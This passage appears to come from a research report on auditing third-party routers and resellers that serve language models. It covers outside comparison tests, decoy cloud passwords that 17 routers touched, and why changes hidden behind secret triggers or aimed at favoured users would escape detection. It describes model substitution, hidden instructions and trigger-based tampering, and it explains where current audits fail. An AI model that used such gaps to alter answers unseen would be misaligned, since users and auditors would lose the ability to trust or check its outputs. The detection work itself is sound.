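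Outside tests do not depend on anyone noticing a bad reply, and they exposed the routers and resellers without the companies' cooperation. They detected differences that were large or affected many answers. The tests seldom revealed the cause, except when they found code in a reply, which is evidence in itself. Wu and colleagues could not tell a substituted model from a hidden instruction, even when a relay got more than half of the questions wrong.

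Decoy credentials can expose interference that leaves the answers unchanged. Liu and colleagues sent decoy passwords for cloud accounts through the routers, and 17 routers touched them. Auditors could look for altered answers in a similar way by sending realistic requests from accounts that resemble those of people an interferer might target, but they would have to guess the target correctly.

We can infer little about how often interference happens from the number of known incidents. Every case in the table involved a reply that someone could recognise as wrong, a difference from an official service on questions that researchers chose, or a person who announced the change. A change that affects only rare inputs containing a secret trigger, or that gives a favoured user a plausible yes, would meet none of these conditions. We would therefore expect such cases to be absent from the public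 record whether they are common or have never occurred.
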